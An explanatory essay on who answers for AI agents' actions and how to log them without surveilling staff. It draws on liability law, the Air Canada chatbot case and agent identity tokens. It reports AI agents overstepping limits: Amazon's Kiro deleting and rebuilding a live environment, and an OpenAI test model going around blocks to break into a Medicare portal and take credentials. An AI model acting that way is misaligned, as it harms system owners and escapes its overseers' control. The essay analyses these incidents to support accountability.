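# Who answers for an AI agent's actions, and how to record it without monitoring staff productivity

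## Why a record of an agent's actions is also a record of a person's work

An AI agent is a system that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. It is built on a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies use agents to write code, sort documents, answer customers and change records. When an agent pays the wrong claim or writes to the wrong customer, a person or a company has to answer for it, because an agent has no legal standing. So organisations keep logs of what their agents do. Those logs also contain employees' names and times of day, so a manager can use them to find out who is responsible for a payment or who worked slowly on a particular day.

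### What an agent does at work

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing. The language model does the planning. Software around the model, which the study calls the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to it. The harness can also escalate an action, which means pausing it until a person approves or rejects it.

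Suppose a customer makes an insurance claim for a burst pipe. The insurer's agent reads the claim form, looks up the policy, finds that it covers burst pipes, compares the plumber's invoice with the usual prices, and then tries to make a payment. Each result shapes what the agent plans next, so if the form lacked a policy number, the agent might search the customer's earlier letters for it. Every lookup and payment is an action that leaves an entry in the log.

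Agents are appealing because they do most of this work without anyone watching. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that the checking a person used to do step by step moves into the permissions an agent holds, the checkpoints where it must stop and the records it leaves. A claims handler who handled the burst pipe claim herself could explain later what she did and why, but if an agent handled it, the log may be the only account.

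In a hypothetical insurance claims office with 40 employees, AI agents take 12,000 actions a day and escalate 300 of them to staff. That averages 300 actions per employee per day, but only 7.5 escalations. A person therefore decides on one action in 40. The other 11,700 are still logged under the name of the employee who set the task, although no one looked at them before they happened.

### The people around an agent

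Each of the office's agents involves four parties. A claims handler sets the task, such as working through the morning's water-damage claims. A reviewer approves or rejects whatever the agent escalates. The accountable owner, here the head of claims, is the named person who answers for the agent and has the power to change or stop it. The employer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, not the one that built it.

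One person can hold several of these roles. In a small office, for example, the handler who starts the agent may also approve its payments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes similar roles, in which the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company that employs them could each bear some of the responsibility. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) go further in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, a business commentary rather than a study. They say the employee goes from merely using the agent to directing and overseeing it. If they are right, agents' logs will contain the names of many ordinary staff, who give the instructions and the approvals.

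Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for every agent, much as a manager answers for a team. Many workplaces do not yet have this arrangement. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey of 2,025 office workers in the US and the UK by the software company Asana. A third of them did not know whom to contact about a problem with AI.

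### One line of the log

Here is a single entry from the invented office, with what an investigator and a curious manager could each get out of it.

| Field | Entry | Use in finding who is responsible | What it reveals about a worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday 12 November 2026, 18:47:09 | Puts events in order; fixes which rules applied | Someone was at work at 18:47 |
| Agent | Claims agent 7 | Identifies the system that acted | Little |
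| Task-setter | J. Pike | Shows on whose behalf the agent acted | How much work Pike hands over, and when |
| Tool | Payments system | Shows which permission the agent used | What kind of work Pike does |
| Action | Pay £1,840 on claim 55213 | States what happened | Which cases Pike handles |
| Approver | T. Arkwright | Names the person who let the payment through | How many cases Arkwright decides, and how often the answer is no |
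| Seconds until approval | 11 | Hints at whether Arkwright had time to read the case | Arkwright's pace and breaks |

Suppose the payment turns out to be a duplicate. From this one line, the investigator learns that agent 7 paid the claim, on a task from Pike, after Arkwright approved it. (This assumes that the office's login and delegation systems tie the agent to the right people, which is a technical problem in itself.) The entry doesn't name the accountable owner, the head of claims, so the investigator also needs a separate register that lists who owns which agent.

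After a month of 20 working days, the same log holds 6,000 timed approvals, or 150 for each of the 40 people if they share the reviewing equally. If the manager sorts them by approver, they are enough to show how long each person usually takes, when they start and stop, whether they slow down after lunch, and how often they refuse. The manager could rank the staff in an afternoon without collecting any new data.

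The ranking might well be wrong, because the field that reveals the most about a worker's pace is also the hardest to interpret. Eleven seconds could mean that Arkwright clicked without reading, that the claim was simple, or that Arkwright already had the file open. A wait of forty minutes could be a long lunch or a long phone call with the customer.

Real products write entries much like this one. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents*, which covers agents that work on software projects, has four key fields: the action, a marker that the actor is an AI agent, a session identifier and the person who initiated the event. None of these measures how long anyone took. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers employers a fuller export from Cowork, its agent for desktop work. It includes the user's email address, the time, the tool, whether the decision was accept or reject, how long the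 tool ran and an estimated cost. Anthropic suggests grouping the costs by account to get a breakdown per user. The export also gives the source of each decision, which matters for responsibility because an "accept" can come from a configuration setting without anyone reviewing the action.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also record something close to "seconds until approval". Its documentation, *Monitoring*, describes an optional trace that includes the time spent waiting for a permission decision. Claude Code also has a per-user count of active time that leaves out idle periods and separates a person's keyboard activity from the agent's running time. Employers get no Cowork data until an administrator sets up a destination for it, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. The data then includes users' email addresses, regardless of what the administrator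 has chosen about capturing content.

### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Accountability is a duty to explain an action, correct it and accept consequences for it. Many writers on algorithms start from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, which describes a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its actions to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For example, the head of claims might explain the duplicate payment to a regulator and correct it.

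Shi and DiFranzo point out that a log can be evidence in such a proceeding but cannot replace it. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agent systems they reviewed, 37 clearly showed records for monitoring an agent's actions, 2 clearly showed ways to recover from a wrong action, and 1 clearly showed a way for people to challenge an action. They chose documents rich in technical detail and could count only what builders had made public, so undisclosed safeguards may exist. Still, the large imbalance suggests that builders describe how they record an agent's actions far more readily than how people can correct or challenge those actions.

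Attribution is the narrower task of establishing which agent took an action, on whose behalf and under whose authority. For example, agent 7 paid claim 55213 on Pike's behalf, under the claims department's authority to pay. An office can establish all of this correctly and still have nobody willing to explain the payment to the customer. Watching an agent is not attribution either. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) points out that visibility alone does not assign legal responsibility. A wall screen could show all 12,000 actions as they happen without showing who answers for them.

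Oversight means observing an agent, judging what it does and intervening when needed. Arkwright does this when refusing a payment because the plumber's invoice predates the leak. This kind of review has to happen before the payment goes through, whereas attribution can wait until something has gone wrong.

The monitoring that matters to employees is the monitoring of people. The ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, applies the term to any monitoring of people who work on an employer's behalf, whether the employer routinely watches everyone or investigates one suspected theft. If the claims office checks which staff accounts opened customer files over a weekend, after a suspected leak, it is monitoring workers even though it isn't measuring their productivity.

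Productivity surveillance is the continuous collection of data about identified workers to judge how much they produce. ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026) includes the account of Lannie Duong, a pharmacist at a medical clinic who often needed interpreters to talk to patients. Duong's employer timed the calls and appointments and asked in performance reviews why each patient took so long.

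The claims office could use the same log for all five. The boundary between oversight and productivity surveillance is less clear in practice than in the definitions. A head of claims who fears that reviewers approve payments without reading them has a good reason to look at approval times. Someone else could use the same table of names and average times to find the slowest reviewer.

### How a security log becomes a timesheet

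American hospitals show how much a log of actions can reveal about people's work, even without AI agents. HIPAA, a federal health privacy law, requires their electronic record systems to log who looks at patients' data. According to *Anesthesia Clinical Workload Estimated From Electronic Health Record Documentation*, each click produces an entry with the action, time, patient and user. The logs were created for security, but researchers found that they could also use them to study clinicians. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* describes five general measures that researchers derive from such logs: counts of actions, lengths of time, recurring sequences, clusters of similar users, and networks of people.

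*Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of log to measure overtime. An observer shadowed 20 emergency physicians for one shift each in 2019, and the team then retrieved log entries for up to 48 hours after each shift. They counted a physician as working while the gaps between logged actions were shorter than a minute. By that rule, the 19 physicians in the analysis spent a median of 1.3 hours at the computer after their shifts ended. No one observed this work, and some of the physicians may have done it at home.

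These physicians had consented, and the researchers wanted to reduce unnecessary computer work. The study was small and covered one hospital, but it shows that a few plain fields are enough to reconstruct somebody's evening. It also shows where such a reconstruction goes wrong. The team had to drop the twentieth physician because administrative duties made that log a poor guide to clinical work. And during the shifts, physicians spent a median of 27% of their time with patients, which a log of clicks captures badly if at all. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* warns that someone has to check such conclusions against what people really did, but a manager with a spreadsheet may not do so.

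Employers use records of this kind to monitor their staff. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, a wider category than agents. Asked why their organisations kept records, 47% included monitoring or improving staff performance among the reasons. Only 18% agreed that reuse of the data was a concern. The percentages are rough because the respondents came from an online recruitment platform and reported on their own workplaces. "Improving staff performance" could also include some harmless training. Even so, nearly half is a large share, and 23% said that employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping.

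An employer may need to know who is responsible for an agent's action without being entitled to know how fast, how late or how steadily each employee works. Alexander Feick of the security company eSentire, quoted by ITPro, says a firm should be able to reconstruct who or what started the work, what evidence and tools the agent used, what it changed, which checks it passed and who approved it. He does not list working speed. Shi and DiFranzo add that different people need different parts of the record. A customer may need to know only what the agent did that concerned them, on what authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

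Checking a worker's hours can still be proper. The ICO gives the example of an employer who finds that a few remote workers started later than their timesheets said. Checking everyone by webcam would probably break the law. Comparing the timesheets with log-on times, and letting the workers explain any differences, serves the same purpose with less intrusion. That employer has a specific suspicion and a limited question, and the legal limits on monitoring depend largely on such things. The head of claims who wants to know who approved the duplicate payment also has a limited question, and can find the answer in one line of the month's 240,000. Ranking the reviewers would require all 6,000 timed approvals, and one duplicate payment doesn't justify that.

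## Who answers for an agent's actions

The claims office's log can show within a minute that agent 7 made a payment on Pike's task with Arkwright's approval, but not which of them should answer for the payment if it was a mistake. Pike may never have seen the claim, and Arkwright may have spent 11 seconds on it.

Several people might now ask who is responsible, and each would mean something different. The customer still waiting for the money would be asking about legal liability. The head of claims would want someone to explain the error and fix it. Arkwright might be wondering about blame.

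### Liability, answerability and blame

Liability is what the organisation legally owes to outsiders. An insurer that pays the wrong person still owes the right one, whether the mistake came from an AI agent, a clerk or a typing error, and even if nobody at the insurer behaved badly. English law also makes an employer pay when its staff injure or defraud somebody in the course of their work, even if it chose them well and supervised them closely. Lawyers call this rule vicarious liability.

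Answerability, the part of accountability that operates inside the organisation, is an employee's duty to explain what happened and put it right. The duty comes with the employee's role. If a handler makes a bad payment while the head of claims is on holiday, the head of claims still has to explain it to the directors afterwards, and nobody treats the explanation as an admission of fault.

Blame is a moral judgement on a person. Since Aristotle, philosophers have accepted two main excuses: the person didn't know what they were doing, or they had no real choice. Blame therefore depends on knowledge and control, which liability often does not require.

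Liability and blame can occur separately. If the agent misreads a smudged form that any careful clerk would also have misread, the insurer can be liable even though no one is to blame. Arkwright can be to blame for approving a payment without reading it, even if the payment happens to be correct and no one is liable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), warned against treating compensation as a substitute for accountability. A company can pay a victim in full without anyone finding out what went wrong.

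An employee may also have to reimburse the employer. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver who had carelessly backed into a colleague, his own father, had to repay his employer for the damages. British insurers, who stood to gain from the ruling, later agreed among themselves not to use it except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct.

### The argument for a named owner

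Reid and colleagues, as the previous section noted, want an identifiable party to answer for every agent. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government agency responsible for cyber security, tells large organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks of their own use of AI. The reasoning behind such advice is something like this:

1. An agent cannot answer for itself.
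2. Someone must be able to explain what it did and repair the damage.
3. Duties that several people share tend to go unperformed.
4. So each agent needs one named person who answers for it.

If someone asks agent 7 why it paid a claim, it will write a fluent explanation. But the explanation may not match whatever produced the payment, and the agent has no job or money to lose if it is false. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission never created one. Such a status, with an insurance fund attached, might let an agent pay compensation, but someone would still have to ring the customer and take away the agent's access to the payments system. Premise 1 is therefore open to some doubt about liability, but much less about answerability.

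In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people hold operators responsible for a machine because the operators know how it will behave and can control it. If a machine learns, however, neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict what it will do. He argued that it would therefore be unjust to blame either of them, and there may be nobody else to blame. The models inside today's agents mostly don't go on learning while they work, but their behaviour in a new situation is still hard to predict, so his concern applies to them too.

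Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the same worry to autonomous weapons. Sparrow considered whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible when one kills the wrong people. The programmer may have warned of the risk, the commander did not choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. Since a just war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons at all.

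These two describe a gap in blame. An organisation can still be liable, because the law often makes it pay without asking whether anyone foresaw the harm. The head of claims can still be answerable, by accepting in advance the duty to explain whatever agent 7 does, including things nobody expected. Accepting that duty doesn't make the head of claims to blame for all of them. The earlier decision to give an unpredictable system the power to make payments also needs examining, because whoever made it did have control over that choice. Sparrow's conclusion gets stronger as the harm gets harder to undo. An office can usually correct a wrong payment of £1,840, so it can tolerate some unpredictability that an army should not.

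Premise 2 sets a requirement that an organisation can fail to meet. No one can yet fully explain why a language model produced one output and not another, but an organisation can explain what information the agent had, which permission it used, and which check should have caught the error. That is normally enough explanation to repair the damage and make a repeat less likely. Repair also needs practical means, since an owner who cannot reverse a payment can do little more than apologise for it. The documents in Shi and DiFranzo's review seldom described such means.

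The political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Nissenbaum found the same problem in software, where a faulty product may combine the work of several teams and companies. She added that people often use the computer as a scapegoat, because "the computer did it" sounds like an explanation and stops further questions.

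Psychologists have tested something close to this premise. John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968) had students talk over an intercom until one of the voices, a recording, seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85% went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. By contrast, Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three cities and found that at least one bystander stepped in during 91% of them. Help was more likely when more bystanders were present. Both studies concern strangers in emergencies, so they are only a rough guide to an office. A street fight is also hard to miss, while a payment to the wrong bank account can easily go unnoticed. The payment is closer to the intercom case because everyone can reasonably assume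 that someone else is checking.

Even if all three premises hold, they support a clear division of duties, not necessarily a single named person. An office could divide the duties by making one person answer for permissions and another for approvals. The case for naming one person is mainly practical, because a customer, a regulator or a worried colleague needs to know whom to contact first.

Naming a single owner has a drawback, however. Thompson rejected the idea that responsibility simply belongs to whoever is at the top, because that person may have contributed little to the outcome. He also rejected spreading it evenly over the whole group. He wanted to ask what each official had done and known. A rule that blames the owner for everything would repeat the mistake of putting all responsibility at the top, but within a department.

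It may also pick the wrong person because blaming the nearest human protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, and much of the public discussion was about them, but years of reliable automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

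Arkwright is in a similar position. The agent does nearly all the work, a person appears at the last moment, and the log then records that person's name. The argument for a named owner still holds, but being named gives the owner only a duty to explain and repair. Whether the owner or anyone else also deserves blame depends on what they could know and do.

### When it is fair to hold someone accountable

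An office can ask anyone involved in an action to explain it, since explaining is a light burden. Consequences such as a warning, a lost bonus or a dismissal need more justification. Four conditions seem necessary for imposing them, and these follow fairly directly from the two traditional excuses of ignorance and compulsion.

The person who answers for an agent's actions needs authority over its permissions. If the IT department decides that agent 7 may pay up to £5,000 without approval, and the head of claims can't lower that limit, then the head of claims is accountable for payments they can't control. The office should either give the head of claims authority over the limit or make the IT department accountable for the payments.

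Adequate information is the next condition. Arkwright can't catch a payment to the wrong person if the approval screen shows only a claim number and an amount. Arkwright might be able to open the full file, but the information in it is barely available if nobody said that opening it was necessary, or if it takes two minutes to load.

Answering for an action also requires time to judge it. The 12,000 actions a day work out at one every 2.4 seconds of an eight-hour day, so the head of claims can't be held answerable for reading them all. The head of claims can set limits, check samples and look into odd patterns, and it is fair to ask whether they did. A reviewer's time for each case depends on how many are waiting, and a long queue can wear down anyone's judgement.

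Finally, the person needs the power to stop the agent. That power is not much use if it requires a director's signature after hours, or if the employee would get into trouble for using it.

People can also create their own excuses. An owner who never asked for a report on the agent's errors can't plead ignorance of them, and a reviewer who had ten minutes but decided in two seconds can't plead lack of time. When someone fails to meet a condition through no fault of their own, it makes sense to ask who could have met it, which is often someone more senior.

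### The employee who started the agent, or the designer of the process

On one view, the employee who sets an agent to work answers for what it does, just as a carpenter answers for what happens with a power saw. This view has some merit because the employee knows the task, can see whether the case is unusual, and will take more care if careless use has consequences. It also keeps the employee from using the tool as an excuse.

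The rival view puts the duty on the people who designed the process, including those who chose the agent, set its permissions and decided which actions need a second person's review. They can prevent a whole class of mistakes at once. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of an accident on the party who could have avoided it most cheaply. With agents, that party will often be the designer, because changing one default setting takes less effort than keeping 40 people vigilant every day. Designers also have less reason to fix a bad default if employees bear all the consequences.

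The designers' view is also hard to apply when a process has many designers. For example, the security team may have written the access rules, a manager may have asked for speed, a supplier may have built the screen, and the person who put it all together may have left. Users are also responsible for some mistakes. No process can do much about an employee who types in a colleague's password to get around a limit.

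Investigators of industrial accidents use a simple test that the psychologist James Reason popularized in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). They ask whether another person with the same training and information would have done the same thing. If the answer is probably yes, punishing the individual won't help, and the process needs attention. If the other person would have stopped, the individual has more to explain. The test is informal and depends on honest guesses, but it is a better way to decide whether to look at the person or the process than asking who was closest to the machine.

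### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small liability case. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the actual policy on the same website, which ruled out applications after the journey. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

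Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small claims, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. He ruled that the company was responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why a customer should know that one part was accurate and another was not. He ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

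Air Canada, as a company, easily meets the four conditions. It chose the chatbot, wrote the policy, had ample time to compare the two, and could switch the chatbot off. Whether any single employee met them is unknown, and the tribunal did not need to find out. The nearest thing to answerability in the case is an email in which an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the airline would update the chatbot.

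The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot was not an agent in the sense used here because it only gave information. Still, if a company answers for what its software tells a customer about a refund, it probably also answers when the software pays the refund to someone else.

### Amazon's "user error"

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division AWS use to track their spending, stopped working for 13 hours in one of the division's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to the summary in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to the system, and Kiro chose to delete the environment and rebuild it.

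In a published rebuttal, Amazon called the event brief and extremely limited, said that no customer had inquired about it, and attributed it to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The two sides also disagree about a second incident with another AI tool. Amazon told GeekWire that the incident happened in a part of the company outside AWS.

The two accounts of the December event conflict less than the argument suggests. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and the newspaper reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, so Kiro probably had more access than anyone intended. The newspaper also reported that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that such changes would normally require. Amazon points out that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action unless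 the user configures it otherwise. But a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

If the engineer switched off Kiro's requests for approval, or granted them without reading, the engineer should explain that. The engineer may not have to answer for the other failures. The permissions were broader than expected, and if this surprised the engineer too, the engineer had neither the authority to set them nor the information that they were wrong. The missing second approval was a gap in the process.

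The best evidence for this reading is Amazon's own defence that the same issue could arise with any developer tool or with manual action. By Reason's test, this means the next engineer would have failed under the same process. Amazon then fixed the process by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The fix shows that the engineer was not the only one with the power to prevent the interruption, though it doesn't prove that the earlier process was negligent.

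"User error" is therefore a poor explanation even if it is accurate. It resembles a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest person takes the blame and the product keeps its reputation, although Amazon did not publicly name the engineer. The company gave a better explanation a month later when it discussed separate problems on its retail website. In one of those, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon addressed both the mistake and the reason it spread, saying that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact than it should have".

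Those retail incidents also show how an explanation can change before it reaches the people who need it. Fortune (2026) relayed reports that an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that the reference was removed before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. The deletion may have been a correction, but a forum can judge that only if it sees both versions and knows who made the change.

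### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics. In a statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI said the model had difficulty finding them and "took actions that we had not authorised it to take". It got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, ran commands there, and retrieved internal files and credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

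The chronology comes from government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out.

| Date (Australian Eastern time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal. (Other reports give 18 June, which it still was in California.) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security staff document the breach, during a review of billions of past runs. |
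| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff find the email in a daily sweep. |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system. |
| Nine days after the email | The prime minister's office learns of the breach. |

OpenAI had both built the agent and set it to work, so there was no customer or supplier to share responsibility. Whoever wrote the task about skin medicines could hardly have foreseen a break-in, and nobody was following the agent's work as it happened. The people who designed the training environment were in a better position, because they had given the model live internet access without the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI has since blocked that access, and it says that its current monitoring would have detected the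 activity and alerted staff for an urgent review. The designers and whoever approved the design are therefore again the people who best meet the conditions for fair accountability.

Blame for the delay is easier to justify than blame for the break-in, although it may still belong to several people. In June no one at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing. By 12 August at the latest, some people did know, and they could have phoned at any time in the 29 days before the company sent its email. The delay didn't result from an unpredictable machine's actions, so Matthias's gap doesn't arise.

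OpenAI's explanation also changed. Its first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, whereas its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A first report after an incident is often wrong, and correcting it is part of answering for the incident. But Services Australia needed to know about the credentials early so that it could change any stolen passwords or keys.

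OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and described its work with Australia on such incidents as one of the ways it would "take accountability". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, answered questions in public at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Sam Altman, the head of the company, declined to attend. Kwon said the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). This is accountability to a forum, in Bovens's sense. It doesn't identify an accountable owner, because the executive who apologises may not be the person who could have stopped the agent in June.

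The Australian government also has failures to explain. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach. The portal was a dated system, and the email waited almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. These failures don't reduce OpenAI's responsibility by much, because weak security doesn't excuse bypassing it. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* recounts that the agent had run into blocks and gone around them.

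Legal consequences have so far been slight. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. Hacking offences generally require a person who knows that the access is unauthorised. In June there may have been no such person, which is the gap that Matthias described. One of the 18 recommendations from the government's review would address this gap by creating a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a company would commit the offence if a model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not need to find a guilty mind behind the agent's act. They would assess the company's precautions instead, which would put the process designers' view into law.

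The Australian government has accepted the recommendations, but it does not plan to bring its AI bill to parliament until 2027. It also wants to make companies report AI breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

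### When the claims agent pays the wrong person

Suppose agent 7 sends the £1,840 for a burst pipe to another customer with the same surname as the claimant. Pike had given the agent the morning's water-damage claims. Arkwright approved the payment after 11 seconds, on a screen that an operations manager had designed. The screen showed the surname, the claim number and the amount, but no address.

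The insurer answers to the customer with the burst pipe. It owes them the £1,840 and shouldn't make them wait while it tries to recover the mistaken payment. It can ask the other customer for the money back. English courts have long allowed this, and the leading old case, *Kelly v Solari* (1841), concerned an insurer that had carelessly paid out on a lapsed life policy. If a supplier's faulty software caused the mix-up, the insurer may also have a claim against the supplier, but that is between the two companies.

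Inside the office, the duties divide according to what each person controlled.

| Person | Answers for | Would deserve blame if |
|---|---|---|
| Head of claims, the accountable owner | Explaining the error, getting the right customer paid, looking for similar errors, restricting or stopping the agent | Earlier reports of mixed-up names had arrived and the head of claims had ignored them |
| Operations manager | The approval screen and the checks before a payment | Reviewers had asked for the address and the manager had refused without a good reason |
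| Arkwright, the reviewer | Using the information on the screen with reasonable care | The screen had shown a mismatch, there was time to read it, and Arkwright had clicked anyway |
| Pike, the task-setter | The instructions and the choice of claims | Pike knew that two customers shared the name and told nobody |

On these facts, Arkwright should describe what was on the screen but has little else to answer for. Another reviewer would very likely have approved the same payment, and spending more than 11 seconds on the review would not have revealed an address. The operations manager has more to explain, and the head of claims has to make sure that the explanation results in a new screen.

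Who answers for an action can still change. If the head of claims had asked for the address field in the spring and a director had refused to save money, the head of claims would still have to ring the customer and explain, but the director would have to explain why the screen lacked the field.

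## Tracing an action to a person

The duties for the misdirected £1,840 were easy to divide because the example supplied the facts: agent 7 paid, Pike set the task and Arkwright approved. A real office has to get those facts from its own computer systems. If all 40 employees run their agents through one shared login, the payments system will record only that login, not the name of the employee whose agent made the payment.

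A complete trace requires five things: an identity unique to the agent, a credential that limits what it can do and for how long, a record of who delegated authority to it, a log entry for each action, and a register that links the agent to its accountable owner. Delegation means granting an agent limited authority to act for a person or organisation. Offices already do most of this for human staff, but it is harder with agents because one agent can run as many copies at once, keep working after staff have gone home, and hand parts of its task to other agents.

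### An identity for the agent

A person has a lasting physical identity that a fingerprint can confirm. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that an agent has no equivalent, since anyone with the right files can run a hundred identical copies. They also distinguish several meanings of an agent's "identity": the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running copy, and the authority a person has given it. The model is the least useful of these to an investigator, because two rival insurers may well use the same one.

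The claims office needs to know which configured agent acted and which running copy of it. If the office starts three copies of agent 7, all three have the same instructions, but only one may have mixed up the surnames. Reid and colleagues therefore want identifiers that distinguish copies, which could look like "claims-agent-7, run 0412".

Any program could claim that name, so something has to check it. Otsuka and colleagues describe SPIFFE, an open standard for doing this. Before issuing a certificate, a separate program inspects the process that requested it, including the account the process runs under and the software it was built from. A rogue program on the same machine therefore can't get agent 7's certificate just by requesting it.

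Some agents exist for only a few seconds, which makes permanent passwords impractical. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), reporting on an international AI safety meeting in Singapore, recommend credentials that cover only stated actions, expire, and don't work if the agent passes them on.

### Acting as Pike or acting for Pike

The credential that agent 7 presents to the payments system is usually an access token, a small signed file unrelated to the tokens of text that language models process. Many systems issue access tokens under OAuth, the family of standards behind "Log in with Google" buttons. The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one access token for another and distinguishes impersonation from delegation.

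If agent 7 impersonates Pike, it receives an access token that looks exactly like Pike's own. Token Protocol Explorer, an interactive demonstration, shows this with Charlie impersonating Bob. The login server checks that Charlie has permission to impersonate Bob, then issues an access token that doesn't identify Charlie. In the claims office, the payments system would record that Pike paid £1,840 at 18:47, even if agent 7 made the payment after Pike had left work.

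If Pike delegates to agent 7 instead, the access token identifies both of them. Decoded, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "claims-office-login",
  "aud": "claims-platform",
  "sub": "j.pike",
  "act": { "sub": "claims-agent-7" },
  "scope": "claims:read invoices:read payments:create",
  "exp": 1794510000
}
```

The "sub" field, short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" field, short for actor, identifies whoever is acting. The "iss" field identifies the server that issued the access token, "aud" identifies the system meant to accept it, and "scope" lists the permitted actions. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, here 19:00 on 12 November 2026.

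To get this access token, agent 7 sends the login server Pike's access token and proof of its own identity. The server checks that agent 7 may act for Pike and signs a new access token with both names in it. The payments system checks the signature, scope and expiry time before it pays. Agent 7 can't add a permission or replace Pike's name, because any change would invalidate the signature.

The payments system can easily lose this distinction by copying only the subject field into its log. The record then shows Pike as the payer, just as if agent 7 had impersonated Pike.

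The early expiry limits the damage from theft, since anyone who obtains an ordinary access token can use it until it expires. Otsuka and colleagues describe a safer kind that also requires the agent to sign every request with a key that only it holds. But expiry causes a problem when a task outlasts Pike's working day. Bengio and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance whether the credential then lapses, passes to someone else or needs a new authorisation. Passing it on is the riskiest option for tracing, because a colleague's name may end up on work that Pike set.

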